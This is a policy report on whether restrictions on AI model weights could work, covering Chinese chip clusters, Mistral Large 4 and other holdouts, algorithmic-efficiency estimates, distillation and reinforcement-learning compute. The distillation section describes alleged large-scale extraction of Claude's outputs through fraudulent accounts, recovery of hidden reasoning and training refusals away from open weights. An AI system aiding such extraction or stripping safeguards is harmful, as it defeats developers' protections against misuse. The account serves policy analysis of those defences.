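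In training, a chip can use the same weights for many tokens at once, so arithmetic is more often the limit and the fivefold gap in computing speed matters more. The chips also all work on the same model and have to combine their changes to the weights after each step before any can continue, so one slow or broken machine can delay thousands. If Nvidia's cluster reaches a share of its rated speed 1.6 to 2 times as large as the Chinese cluster's, a fivefold gap in rated speed becomes an eight- to tenfold gap in practice. Using more chips to make up for their slower speed also adds more communication and more parts that can fail.

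### The rest of the programme

All these times cover only the final pretraining run. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham think this run may use a fifth or less of the total compute, which also includes experiments and post-training. Developing a model like K3 would then take at least 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about eight months on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs. They estimate that 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950-series chips, available for much of a year, could support this.

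DeepSeek's V3 shows that the final training run can be a misleading guide to a developer's computing resources. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a 2025 paper from a Washington think tank, notes that V3 took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800s, which would cost about $5.6 million to rent. It also cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that DeepSeek and its parent company had 50,000 Nvidia chips of that generation and had spent $1.63 billion on servers. That many chips could supply 2.788 million chip-hours in less than two and a half days.

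The other four-fifths of the compute is easier to spread out, because small experiments, evaluations and much of post-training can run on separate clusters with chips from different makers. This leaves the large Huawei clusters for the final run. Combining chips from different makers in a single run is much harder because their software and networks differ, so a shortage of matching chips mainly limits the final run. Developers short of compute overall can learn less before starting that run.

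### DeepSeek's site in Inner Mongolia

DeepSeek may soon have far more Huawei chips than the 16,000 that Liang mentioned. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* cites a Bloomberg report that the site, at Ulanqab, would be about one gigawatt and could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan. Bloomberg's sources did not give the number or type of chips, so OhmyNews is still the only source for the figure of 160,000 Ascend 950DTs.

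The two reports may describe different stages of the project. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 16,000 Ascend chips draw about 23 megawatts, so 160,000 would need roughly 230 megawatts, less than a quarter of the reported capacity.

The chips seem to be meant for inference, and The Next Web says DeepSeek is reportedly developing its own inference chip, which might eventually replace Huawei's. But a cluster built for inference can also train models if its network is good enough. At the speed assumed for the K3 estimate, 160,000 950DTs could finish a K3-sized run in about 15 days and a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about nine weeks (five at 40 percent utilisation). DeepSeek would have to stop using those chips to serve users during training, unless it trained the model before the site opened to users.

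### From a finished run to published weights

Developers seldom publish their failures. The R2 attempt became known only through unnamed sources, and other companies may have given up without anyone reporting it. The published cases therefore cannot show how often such attempts succeed. But a well-staffed company very likely can pretrain a large model on Chinese-designed chips, since both Huawei and Meituan report having done so.

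They are much weaker evidence about efficiency or about whether Chinese chips can train frontier models. Meituan could have finished its run despite poor utilisation by using more chips for longer. The run used about 10²⁵ FLOP, around 1 percent of what the previous section assumed for the largest runs of 2026. Nobody has yet reported a 10²⁶ FLOP run on Chinese chips, which would require more machines to keep working together for longer.

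LongCat-2.0 also does not prove that China can train such a model without foreign suppliers. If the chips were 910Bs or 910Cs, many probably contained foreign parts. A similar run on 950DTs with Chinese memory would be a better test.

A model can still undermine a restriction on weights even if it was inefficient to train or not made entirely from Chinese parts. Meituan has published LongCat-2.0's weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify them, and Nugraha notes that a single machine with eight Nvidia B300s can run the model. A restriction set at or below LongCat-2.0's level of capability could no longer prevent access to models that capable, even if Meituan never got another chip.

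## Training reports: large models from countries other than the United States and China

Organisations in China and the United States release most of the world's large models, and their combined share seems to be growing. A restriction on model weights that both countries joined would still have to address any third country whose developers could publish comparable weights.

### Counting producers by country

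Akimitsu also applies the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared percentage shares, to the nationality of the organisations that produce frontier models. For 2023 the result is roughly 2,977, equivalent to 3.4 producer countries of equal size. For the first seven months of 2026 it is roughly 5,539, equivalent to only 1.8.

The 2026 figure is based on only 23 models. If each model counts for one country, the only split that gives 5,539 is 16 models from one country, 6 from another and 1 from a third. If the leading country had released one fewer model and the second country one more, the index would have been 5,198.

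The 2025 sample is larger, with 79 Chinese models and 68 American ones out of 164. Those two shares contribute 4,040 points to the index. The other 17 models would add about 107 points if they all came from one country, and 6 if each came from a different country. The index therefore hardly changes with the number of smaller producers, but that number matters most for a weight restriction because a country with a single strong model can be a holdout.

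The same data show much less concentration by developer than by country. Akimitsu's index for individual developers was around 490 in 2025, equivalent to about 20 developers of equal size. The number of independent decisions about publishing could therefore be close to 2 if governments control release, or close to 20 if laboratories do.

A loose definition of "frontier" also affects the count. Akimitsu's sample comes from Epoch AI, which keeps several lists of models. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) uses one of these lists, which includes every known model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. This may not be the list behind the index, but it shows the effect of a low threshold. About 32 H100s could train a model at that threshold in 90 days, so the list can include countries far from the frontier. A model released in five sizes may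 also appear five times, and a model whose authors work in two countries counts for both. The best model from each country is more useful for finding holdouts than the number of models.

### France: Mistral Large 4

The strongest known model from outside the United States and China is Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral opened in preview on 6 October 2026. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 29 October that the weights were available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

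Mistral describes Large 4 as a mixture-of-experts model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, though its later model card gives 1.05 trillion and 52 billion. The company says it trained the model from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs in its own European data centres. *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) rounds the GPU count to 4,000 and puts the training time at roughly two months.

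These figures allow a rough estimate of the training compute. The estimate for Kimi K3 in the previous section implies that a GB300, a chip of the same generation, performs about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. At that speed,

3,800 × (1.1 × 10¹⁵) × 60 × 86,400 ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This figure is probably too high, because with 49 billion active parameters, that much compute would be enough to train on about 74 trillion tokens, twice as many as Meituan used for LongCat-2.0. At half the speed, the run would have taken 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and trained on 37 trillion tokens, which is more typical. Either way, Mistral Large 4 took about as much compute as LongCat-2.0 or Kimi K3, and 1 or 2 percent of the 10²⁷ FLOP assumed earlier for the largest runs of 2026.

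Punto Informatico's *Mistral Large 4, il modello AI con cui l'Europa sfida USA* reports that Mistral's Pierre Stock claims Chinese competitors use two to three times as many GPUs as Mistral. Such comparisons depend on how powerful the chips are. Meituan used 50,000 Huawei chips, but if eight to ten of those match one GB300 in training, its cluster was equivalent to only 5,000 to 6,250 GB300s.

Mistral's cluster of 3,800 Grace Blackwell GPUs had the rated speed of about 9,500 H100s, or 0.05 percent of the computing power that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. At $40,000 each, Epoch AI's price estimate for an Nvidia B300, the GPUs would cost about $150 million, not counting networking and buildings. Many governments and large companies could afford that. A shortage of hardware prevents few of the countries that the United States is willing to supply from training at this scale.

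Training experience may be harder to acquire than computing power. Before Large 4, Mistral had already trained the 675-billion-parameter Mistral Large 3 from scratch on 3,000 Nvidia H200s. The cluster for Large 4 had about three times the rated computing power.

### How much a French holdout matters

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave the preview 38 points on its general index. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports that this was the highest score from outside the United States and China, but that at least five Chinese open-weight models scored between 39 and 46. As long as Chinese developers keep publishing their weights, a French model at this level adds little to the capabilities that anyone can download.

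France would matter much more if China joined a restriction, because an agreement between the two largest producers would be most vulnerable to the third. Chinese weights already released would stay online, but Mistral's next model might be the best new one available, and the restriction could then limit access only to models more capable than that.

The gap to the Chinese models was also small enough to change within weeks. Mistral reports that its model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of working through a computer's command line, rose from 28 to 41 percent after three more weeks of reinforcement learning following the preview. GLM-5.3, one of the best Chinese open models, scored 40 percent.

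Mistral Large 4 was still well behind the best closed model of the same month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In blind code comparisons that Mistral published, graders preferred Mistral Large 4 to Kimi K3 64 percent of the time, but to Claude Opus 5.5 only 22 percent of the time.

Cybersecurity results are harder to interpret. Mistral Large 4 scored 82 percent, the highest of any model, on a test of reproducing and repairing software flaws, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the tasks. On another test in the same set, GPT-6 Astra scored 37 percent and Mistral's preview scored 16 percent. The first test measures what users can get a model to do, which depends partly on its safeguards. That may matter as much as ability for a restriction aimed at dangerous cyber capabilities, because anyone who holds the weights can try to train the refusals away.

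Mistral gave state authorities and cybersecurity companies access to a less restricted version of Mistral Large 4 before it released the weights. A government that wanted to stop publication would have had about three weeks to act, and could have done very little afterwards. According to IO+'s *Mistral Large 4* (2026), the licence lets users download, modify and run the model but forbids selling access to it without Mistral's permission.

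### South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Switzerland

Organizations in other countries have trained large models from scratch with less compute. South Korea's LG AI Research reported training K-EXAONE on 11 trillion tokens. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon 180B on Amazon's cloud. In Switzerland, the public universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre trained Apertus on the centre's Alps machine in Lugano. These models date from 2023 to early 2026, so they show only the minimum each country can do.

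The compute figures in the table come from the usual formula, except for Mistral's, which comes from the cluster.

| Model | Country | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 (2026) | France | 1 trillion (49 billion active) | 37–74 trillion (implied) | 1.1–2.2 × 10²⁵ | 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | Switzerland | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | up to 4,096 Nvidia GH200 |
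| Falcon 180B (2023) | United Arab Emirates | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 |
| K-EXAONE (2026) | South Korea | 236 billion (23 billion active) | 11 trillion | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | Nvidia |

None of the three was close to the best model of its time. Falcon 180B scored about 70 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, when OpenAI's GPT-4 had already scored 86. K-EXAONE scored about 79 percent on GPQA Diamond, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released a few weeks earlier, scored about 92. The Swiss team prioritized openness and published its data and methods as well as the weights.

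A country's best-known model may not show that the country can train one from scratch. K2 Think, which a university in Abu Dhabi and the technology company G42 released in 2025, is a further-trained version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its developers needed far less compute because Alibaba had already done the pretraining. If Alibaba and others stopped publishing weights, developers who depend on them would have only older models to build on. They could also learn to train their own, as the same university later did with K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained from scratch.

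Training a model "from scratch" means only that the developer did not start from another model's weights. The training data may still include text that other models wrote, so a developer can pretrain its own model and also benefit from distillation.

### Dependence on American chips

All four clusters in the table used Nvidia chips, which Nvidia designs in the United States and TSMC manufactures, mostly in Taiwan. The American government could therefore make future supplies conditional on the buyer's country joining a restriction on model weights. The 2025 American rule that sorted countries into tiers for chip exports was one way to attach conditions.

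The United States has the most leverage over developers that rent their computing power from American companies. It could have ordered Amazon to stop the Falcon training run partway through. Mistral owns its cluster, and its chips will keep working if the United States refuses to sell it more. The cluster could repeat a run of 10²⁵ FLOP about every two months until the chips wore out. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, in two years the same cluster could train a model as capable as one that now takes about 10²⁶ FLOP. Refusing to sell Mistral new chips would slow its growth but would not stop it from publishing models at its current level.

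Mistral may already have access to many more chips than it used for this model. The Decoder's *Mistral AI launches Mistral Compute to deliver private AI infrastructure* describes a cloud service with 18,000 Grace Blackwell chips at a data centre in Essonne, near Paris. If all are running, they equal about 45,000 H100s and could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about nine weeks, but Mistral would have to take them from its cloud customers for that time.

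A recent case suggests that the United States might put such pressure on an ally. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes an American directive of June 2026 that required licences before Anthropic could provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, including businesses and governments in allied countries. The directive covered access to models, not sales of chips, but it shows that an alliance does not guarantee supply.

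Some of these countries' governments could use their role in chip production as leverage. Nvidia's chips depend on Dutch lithography machines and largely on South Korean memory. ASML, which sells the machines, and Samsung, which sells memory, have each led a funding round for Mistral, according to Punto Informatico, but neither can supply it with a finished AI cluster. Countries such as Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates control no comparable step in chip production.

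### Could middle powers pool their compute?

Few countries could train a frontier model alone. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 survey that found public cloud regions with GPUs in only 30 countries. China and the United States together had 49 such regions, and all other countries combined had 52. Many of these regions have chips better suited to running models than training them, so far fewer than 30 countries are potential holdouts. Woodward and Rogoyski think nearly all states are unable to train models at the leaders' pace, and they recommend, among other things, that countries pool their capability regionally.

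Europe 2031 forecasts that Europe will have about 2 gigawatts of AI compute by the end of 2026 and almost 21 by 2031, with France holding 37 percent of the 2031 total. Elsewhere, developers have announced large sites totaling 5 gigawatts in the United Arab Emirates, 5 in India, 4 in South Korea, 3.6 in Canada, 3.5 in Saudi Arabia and 2.5 in Brazil. Europe 2031 forecasts that Europe will build most of its announced projects but describes the multi-gigawatt plans elsewhere as riskier.

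At the start of 2026, the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents and 30 gigawatts of AI data centres, or roughly 670,000 per gigawatt. At that ratio, Europe's 2 gigawatts would hold about 1.3 million H100-equivalents. A quarter of them could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in 90 days if they worked as one cluster.

The data centres in Europe don't work as one cluster, and Europe's governments do not control most of them. The forecast counts data centres by location, so it includes sites that American companies own or rent. Even Europe 2031's more ambitious scenario, in which Europe has 15 percent of the world's compute by 2031, relies partly on attracting investment from American AI companies. Most of the extra capacity in that scenario would arrive only in 2030 or 2031, because large data centres take years to build.

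Distance between sites is also a problem. If two sites each trained a copy of a model with 1 trillion parameters and exchanged weight updates after every step, each site would have to send 2 terabytes per step, at two bytes per parameter. That would take 16 seconds over a link of 1 terabit a second. A training step on 60 million tokens takes only about 4 seconds on a cluster like Mistral's at the higher speed assumed above, so the chips would be idle most of the time. Developers can let each site run for many steps between exchanges, but published experiments with this method have mostly involved much smaller models. Training at one large site avoids the problem, but the partners would have to agree on which country hosts it.

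The largest training runs would also grow while Europe was building. A run of 1.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the size projected earlier for 2028, would occupy about 5.8 million H100-equivalents for 90 days, or about 40 percent of the number that 21 gigawatts could power at today's efficiency. More efficient chips would reduce that share, but a pooled European effort in 2031 would still need a large part of the continent's compute to match the largest run projected for 2028.

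A fixed threshold is much easier to reach and may not require pooling. IO+ reports that Mistral plans to have 1 gigawatt of its own capacity by 2030. At today's efficiency, that would be enough to complete a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in about six weeks.

Pooling could strengthen or weaken a restriction. If the partners had to approve publication jointly, a European project would add only one actor able to publish the weights, while separate national projects might add several. But if each partner received its own copy of the weights, any of them could publish the model, including countries that could not have trained it themselves.

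## Efficiency estimates: how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

The claim that Mistral's cluster could match a much larger run in two years assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year (e = 3). The delay calculations mostly used the same value. This fall is usually called "algorithmic progress", though much of it comes from better training data. The value of 3 comes from the oldest of several estimates for language models. Other estimates range from about 1.6 to 60, and most of the researchers who produced them warn against relying on any single figure.

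### Trends in published models

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) relates a model's performance to its size, the amount of text used to train it, and its date. It counts any improvement that size and data cannot explain as algorithmic progress. According to the summary in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months across 231 models from 2012 to 2023, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.7 each year, usually rounded to 3.

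Budgets and methods improved together over those years, so a fit of this kind can't easily separate their effects. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods on any given date. Parker Whitfill objects that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the estimate, an objection that one of the study's authors calls potentially devastating in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. With updated data, the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 64 times a year.

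A second difficulty is finding a measure of performance that works for many years. On any one benchmark, old models all score near zero and new ones near 100 percent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale by fitting

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, provided that other models link the tests they did take. Ho and colleagues then related capability to training compute:

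capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute with unchanged methods, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from families of models that one developer had trained in several sizes with the same recipe. The average was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so

e = exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on k, which comes from only twelve models, all from Meta's Llama series. The original Llama models give a rate of 5 and Llama 2 gives 4, but Llama 3.1 gives 20. Ho and colleagues distrust the figure of 20 but found no good reason to leave it out. Their full range is 1 to 50.

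Scher (2025), in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, used a simpler method. For each of several scores on Artificial Analysis's index, he found the models that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model, and drew a trend line through them. The median trend is a 16-fold fall in the compute needed each year. An average weighted toward the scores he trusted most gives a fall of about 60-fold a year. His best guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

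Scher distinguishes progress at the frontier from "catch-up" progress, which is how quickly anyone can repeat an existing capability with less compute. Catch-up progress is the kind that matters for a holdout. The lines have few points, though. At one score the method gives a rate of 30,000, partly because the line starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same band about a week later with much less, and methods are very unlikely to have improved that much in a week. The line is still steep without Grok 3. One commenter who considered the method unreliable nevertheless forecast that the compute needed for one score would fall roughly thirteenfold over the next year.

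### Retraining models with old methods

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher controls what changes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports ablation tests, which reversed individual innovations in a small modern language model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings, including the switch from the LSTM (the leading earlier design) to the transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold reduction, but the actual combined reduction was 7.9-fold. Including published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, data and tokenizers (which split text into tokens) brings the total to about 76-fold. The 2024 study's rate implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, almost 300 times as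 much.

Gundlach and colleagues think most of the missing gain appears only in large training runs. They trained transformers and LSTMs in a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one. This happens when loss falls faster with compute for one design than for the other. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove is a × C^(−α) for the transformer and b × C^(−β) for the LSTM, with α larger than β (a and b are constants here). Setting the two equal gives

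LSTM compute ÷ transformer compute = constant × (transformer compute)^(α/β − 1)

The exponent is positive, so the saving grows with the size of the training run. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023, gives a 352-fold saving from the switch to transformers alone. Better balancing of model size against training data saves a further factor of 3.7. Smaller innovations bring the total saving to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

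For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han ran a different retraining experiment, combining publicly known training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. Moving from the oldest recipe and data to the newest reduced it by a factor of about 15, or 1.57 a year. They expect some recipe improvements to matter more in larger runs, and careful data filtering to matter less.

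| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | public recipes and data, retrained at up to 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.57 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | known innovations, extended to 2023 compute | 2.1 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 |
| Ho and colleagues | the most capable models, on linked benchmarks | 6 |
| Epoch AI | best guess for all training | 10 |
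| Scher | cheapest model at each score, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The lowest cover pretraining in small runs with public methods. The highest include reasoning models, which need less training compute for a given score partly because they use more compute to answer each question. Scher also includes distilled models, while Ho and colleagues tried to leave them out. Developers may tune newer models to do well on popular benchmarks, which would exaggerate progress measured by test scores. The estimates also depend on the target score. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that a hard target makes algorithms seem responsible for almost all the improvement, since an old design might never have reached it with any realistic amount of compute.

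*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates with halving times of six to eight months. Their close agreement can be misleading, because one is for the compute needed to train a model and another is for the cost of running one.

### Who benefits from gains that need scale

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, developers with little compute have gained much less from better algorithms than those with a lot. They estimate a total efficiency gain since 2012 of perhaps 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP, compared with 3,360-fold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. On average, each tenfold increase in compute raised the gain about 2.3-fold. A university laboratory with a millionth of the leader's compute would have missed nearly all of the leader's gain, while a developer with a tenth would have received a little under half of it.

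That is a much smaller handicap, and China's developers have already trained models at 10²⁵ FLOP, where transformers have long been standard. The finding matters more for a holdout whose compute stops growing. The delay formula treats growth in compute and growth in efficiency as separate, but if many new methods help only in larger runs, a country whose compute is held constant also misses part of the efficiency gain.

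The evidence for this is still thin. The largest models in the scaling experiments had about 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation to 2023 compute covers several untested orders of magnitude. Epoch AI raised this objection to an earlier version of the work. *Algorithmic progress in language models* found a negligible change over time in the relationship between scale and performance. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds the largest effects of technical progress below the frontier, which suggests that smaller developers benefit a great deal.

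The same paper found that shared improvements raised efficiency 7.5-fold over the period it studied, but that developers differed by up to 61-fold in the compute they needed for the same capability. Some of that difference comes from methods they keep secret, so a very good laboratory could be ahead of richer rivals.

### Distillation

Distillation, which trains a new model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher), also saves compute. The student can learn from the teacher's answers, the reasoning behind them, or the teacher's judgments about which answers are better. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the teacher's training compute, according to Epoch AI. Published figures usually count only the compute used to train the student, so distillation can look like algorithmic progress even though someone else used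 compute to train the teacher.

Distillation depends on the outputs of an existing model, which limits what it can do. Epoch AI notes that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can make a cheaper version of the best existing model, but it does not make higher capabilities possible at 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer can improve the student further with its own reinforcement learning, but it must fund that progress itself. Distillation can therefore bring a holdout close behind the leader much sooner than it could help the holdout take the lead. If the leader keeps its best model for internal use, the holdout cannot collect that model's outputs.

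A student model can learn a teacher model's skills without learning its refusals. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that even harmless coding answers may teach a student skills that also apply to cyberattacks. In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) quotes a White House memorandum's claim that models distilled without permission do not fully match the original. He argues that this is no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity skills of GLM 5.1, a Chinese model. But much of a strong student's ability may come from its own developer's work, so one good result doesn't show how much distillation contributed.

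Distillation is a problem for a weight restriction mainly because it doesn't require the teacher's weights. CNAS (2026) points out that distillation gets around the security measures American companies use to prevent weight theft. Even if a restriction kept every frontier model's weights private, holdouts could still distill those models as long as the models' owners sold access.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models on a large scale. It alleged that they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with the models, in breach of its terms. OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek eleven days earlier in a letter to a congressional committee, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial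 intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Both accounts come from the accusers themselves. China has rejected such claims and threatened countermeasures if the United States uses them to contain Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

Critics point out that the American companies are also accused of training on other people's work without permission. American developers may also distill Chinese models. Tom's Hardware cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American developer, used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. Kimi's weights are public, so Moonshot could not have stopped this by closing accounts.

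Even if Anthropic's figures are right, training the student models would still have required large clusters. At an assumed 2,000 tokens per exchange, 16 million exchanges come to 32 billion tokens, about a thousandth of what Meituan used to pretrain LongCat-2.0. That much data could replace a lot of expensive post-training work, but not pretraining. DistilBERT's saving was much larger because the student was small and its developers had the teacher's weights.

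American developers have since strengthened their defences. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies share information about suspected campaigns through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic said that new safeguards had cut by 90 to 99 percent the amount of Claude's reasoning that distillers could extract. It also accused another Chinese developer, Z.ai, of trying to distil Claude while developing GLM-5.3. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report The Straits Times published as *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. OpenAI reports that attempts to recover hidden reasoning in an internal test succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra.

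Both companies were measuring their own defences, mainly how well they protect hidden reasoning. Customers still have to see the answers they pay for. Tom's Hardware also reports that foreign developers have bought records of conversations from legitimate accounts, which are much harder to block.

### How far the delay moves

This table shows the delay that the formula gives under each estimate for a holdout with a tenth of the leader's compute. For a holdout with a hundredth of the leader's compute, every delay would double.

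| Yearly fall in compute needed (e) | Delay if the holdout's compute triples each year | Delay if it does not grow |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | 18 months | 5.1 years |
| 3 | 13 months | 2.1 years |
| 6 | 10 months | 15 months |
| 16 | 7 months | 10 months |
| 60 | 5 months | 7 months |

For a holdout whose compute is growing, the difference between 3-fold and 60-fold annual efficiency gains changes the delay by only about eight months. The low estimates matter much more, mainly for a holdout whose compute has stopped growing. If efficiency improves only 1.57-fold a year for such a country, chip controls could delay it for five years instead of two.

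Scher's rates come closest to measuring what a holdout does, but they already include some distillation. Using his rate of 16 or 60 and then reducing the gap for distillation would count part of the saving twice. His rates may also be too high for a holdout that has lost access to good teacher models.

### What happens to a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP

Suppose a restriction covers every model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, because its authors consider models trained at that level today to be dangerous. Two years later, a model with the same capability would need much less compute:

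| Yearly fall in compute needed (e) | Compute needed after two years (FLOP) | H100s needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | 13,000 |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 |
| 6 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 900 |
| 16 | 3.9 × 10²³ | 130 |
| 60 | 2.8 × 10²² | 9 |

The last row is hard to believe as a forecast, since it implies that about one server could do in three months what now takes 32,000 H100s. But even at a rate of 3, the compute needed for the run would fall far below the threshold. Kimi K3, at an estimated 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is already below it.

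*The Closing Window* (2026) therefore argues that governments would have to keep lowering a compute threshold, and that the necessary training runs could eventually fit on clusters too small to monitor. Each reduction would also bring more developers under the rule, along with more models that are harmless. Governments would also have to guess how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. If they lowered the threshold threefold a year but the compute needed fell 16-fold a year, the threshold would be 28 times too high after two years.

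A threshold meant to cover only the frontier would have to rise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP and that compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a threshold set at 10²⁶ FLOP would have to rise to 2.5 × 10²⁷ in two years to stay level with the largest runs, whereas it would have to fall to 1.1 × 10²⁵ to keep covering the original capability if e is 3.

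Distillation weakens the threshold further unless the rule also counts the teacher model's compute. A developer could use a teacher trained with 10²⁷ FLOP to train a student model with 10²⁵ FLOP, then publish the student's weights without exceeding the limit.

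## Scaling experiments: post-training and inference-time compute

A compute threshold works best if developers improve models mainly by using more compute for pretraining. They can also use it for reinforcement learning after pretraining, or to let the finished model work longer on each question (inference-time scaling). If these methods can replace much of pretraining, a country without a giant cluster might still reach the frontier.

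OpenAI's GPT-5 suggests that post-training and inference-time compute can replace some pretraining compute. Each earlier GPT generation used about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining compute to continue this trend. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model.

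### Reinforcement learning, step by step

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the process in detail. DeepSeek started with the pretrained version of its V3 model and applied reinforcement learning directly, without first showing the model any worked solutions. The result was an experimental model called R1-Zero. Each training step had four parts:

1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, such as maths problems with known solutions.
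2. Software scored each answer. A maths answer got 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, plus a separate reward for following the required format.
3. Software compared each score with the others for the same question: advantage = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation.
4. Software adjusted the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

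If 4 of the 16 answers to a question are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, ignoring the format reward. Each right answer then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The model must therefore be able to solve some of the problems before reinforcement learning begins, which is one reason the method needs a good pretrained model.

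R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 training steps. Its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the compute for this training at 100,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, or 3.75 percent of the pretraining compute. At $2 per chip-hour, the rental price assumed in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), that would cost $200,000, compared with $5.3 million for pretraining. A cluster of 512 chips could complete the training in about eight days.

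These figures leave out failed attempts and earlier experiments. Even so, a developer who already has a strong pretrained model can add a lot of reasoning ability with a small cluster. The pretrained model can come from published weights, as it did for K2 Think, which was built in Abu Dhabi on a model from Alibaba.

### Why generation can run on weaker chips

In reinforcement learning, generating the answers takes a minority of the arithmetic but usually most of the time. Training uses roughly 10 operations per parameter for each token of an answer, and only 2 of those are for generation. But the model generates one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. If they reached 5 percent of their rated speed during generation and 40 percent otherwise, generation would account for a fifth of the operations but two-thirds of the chip time.

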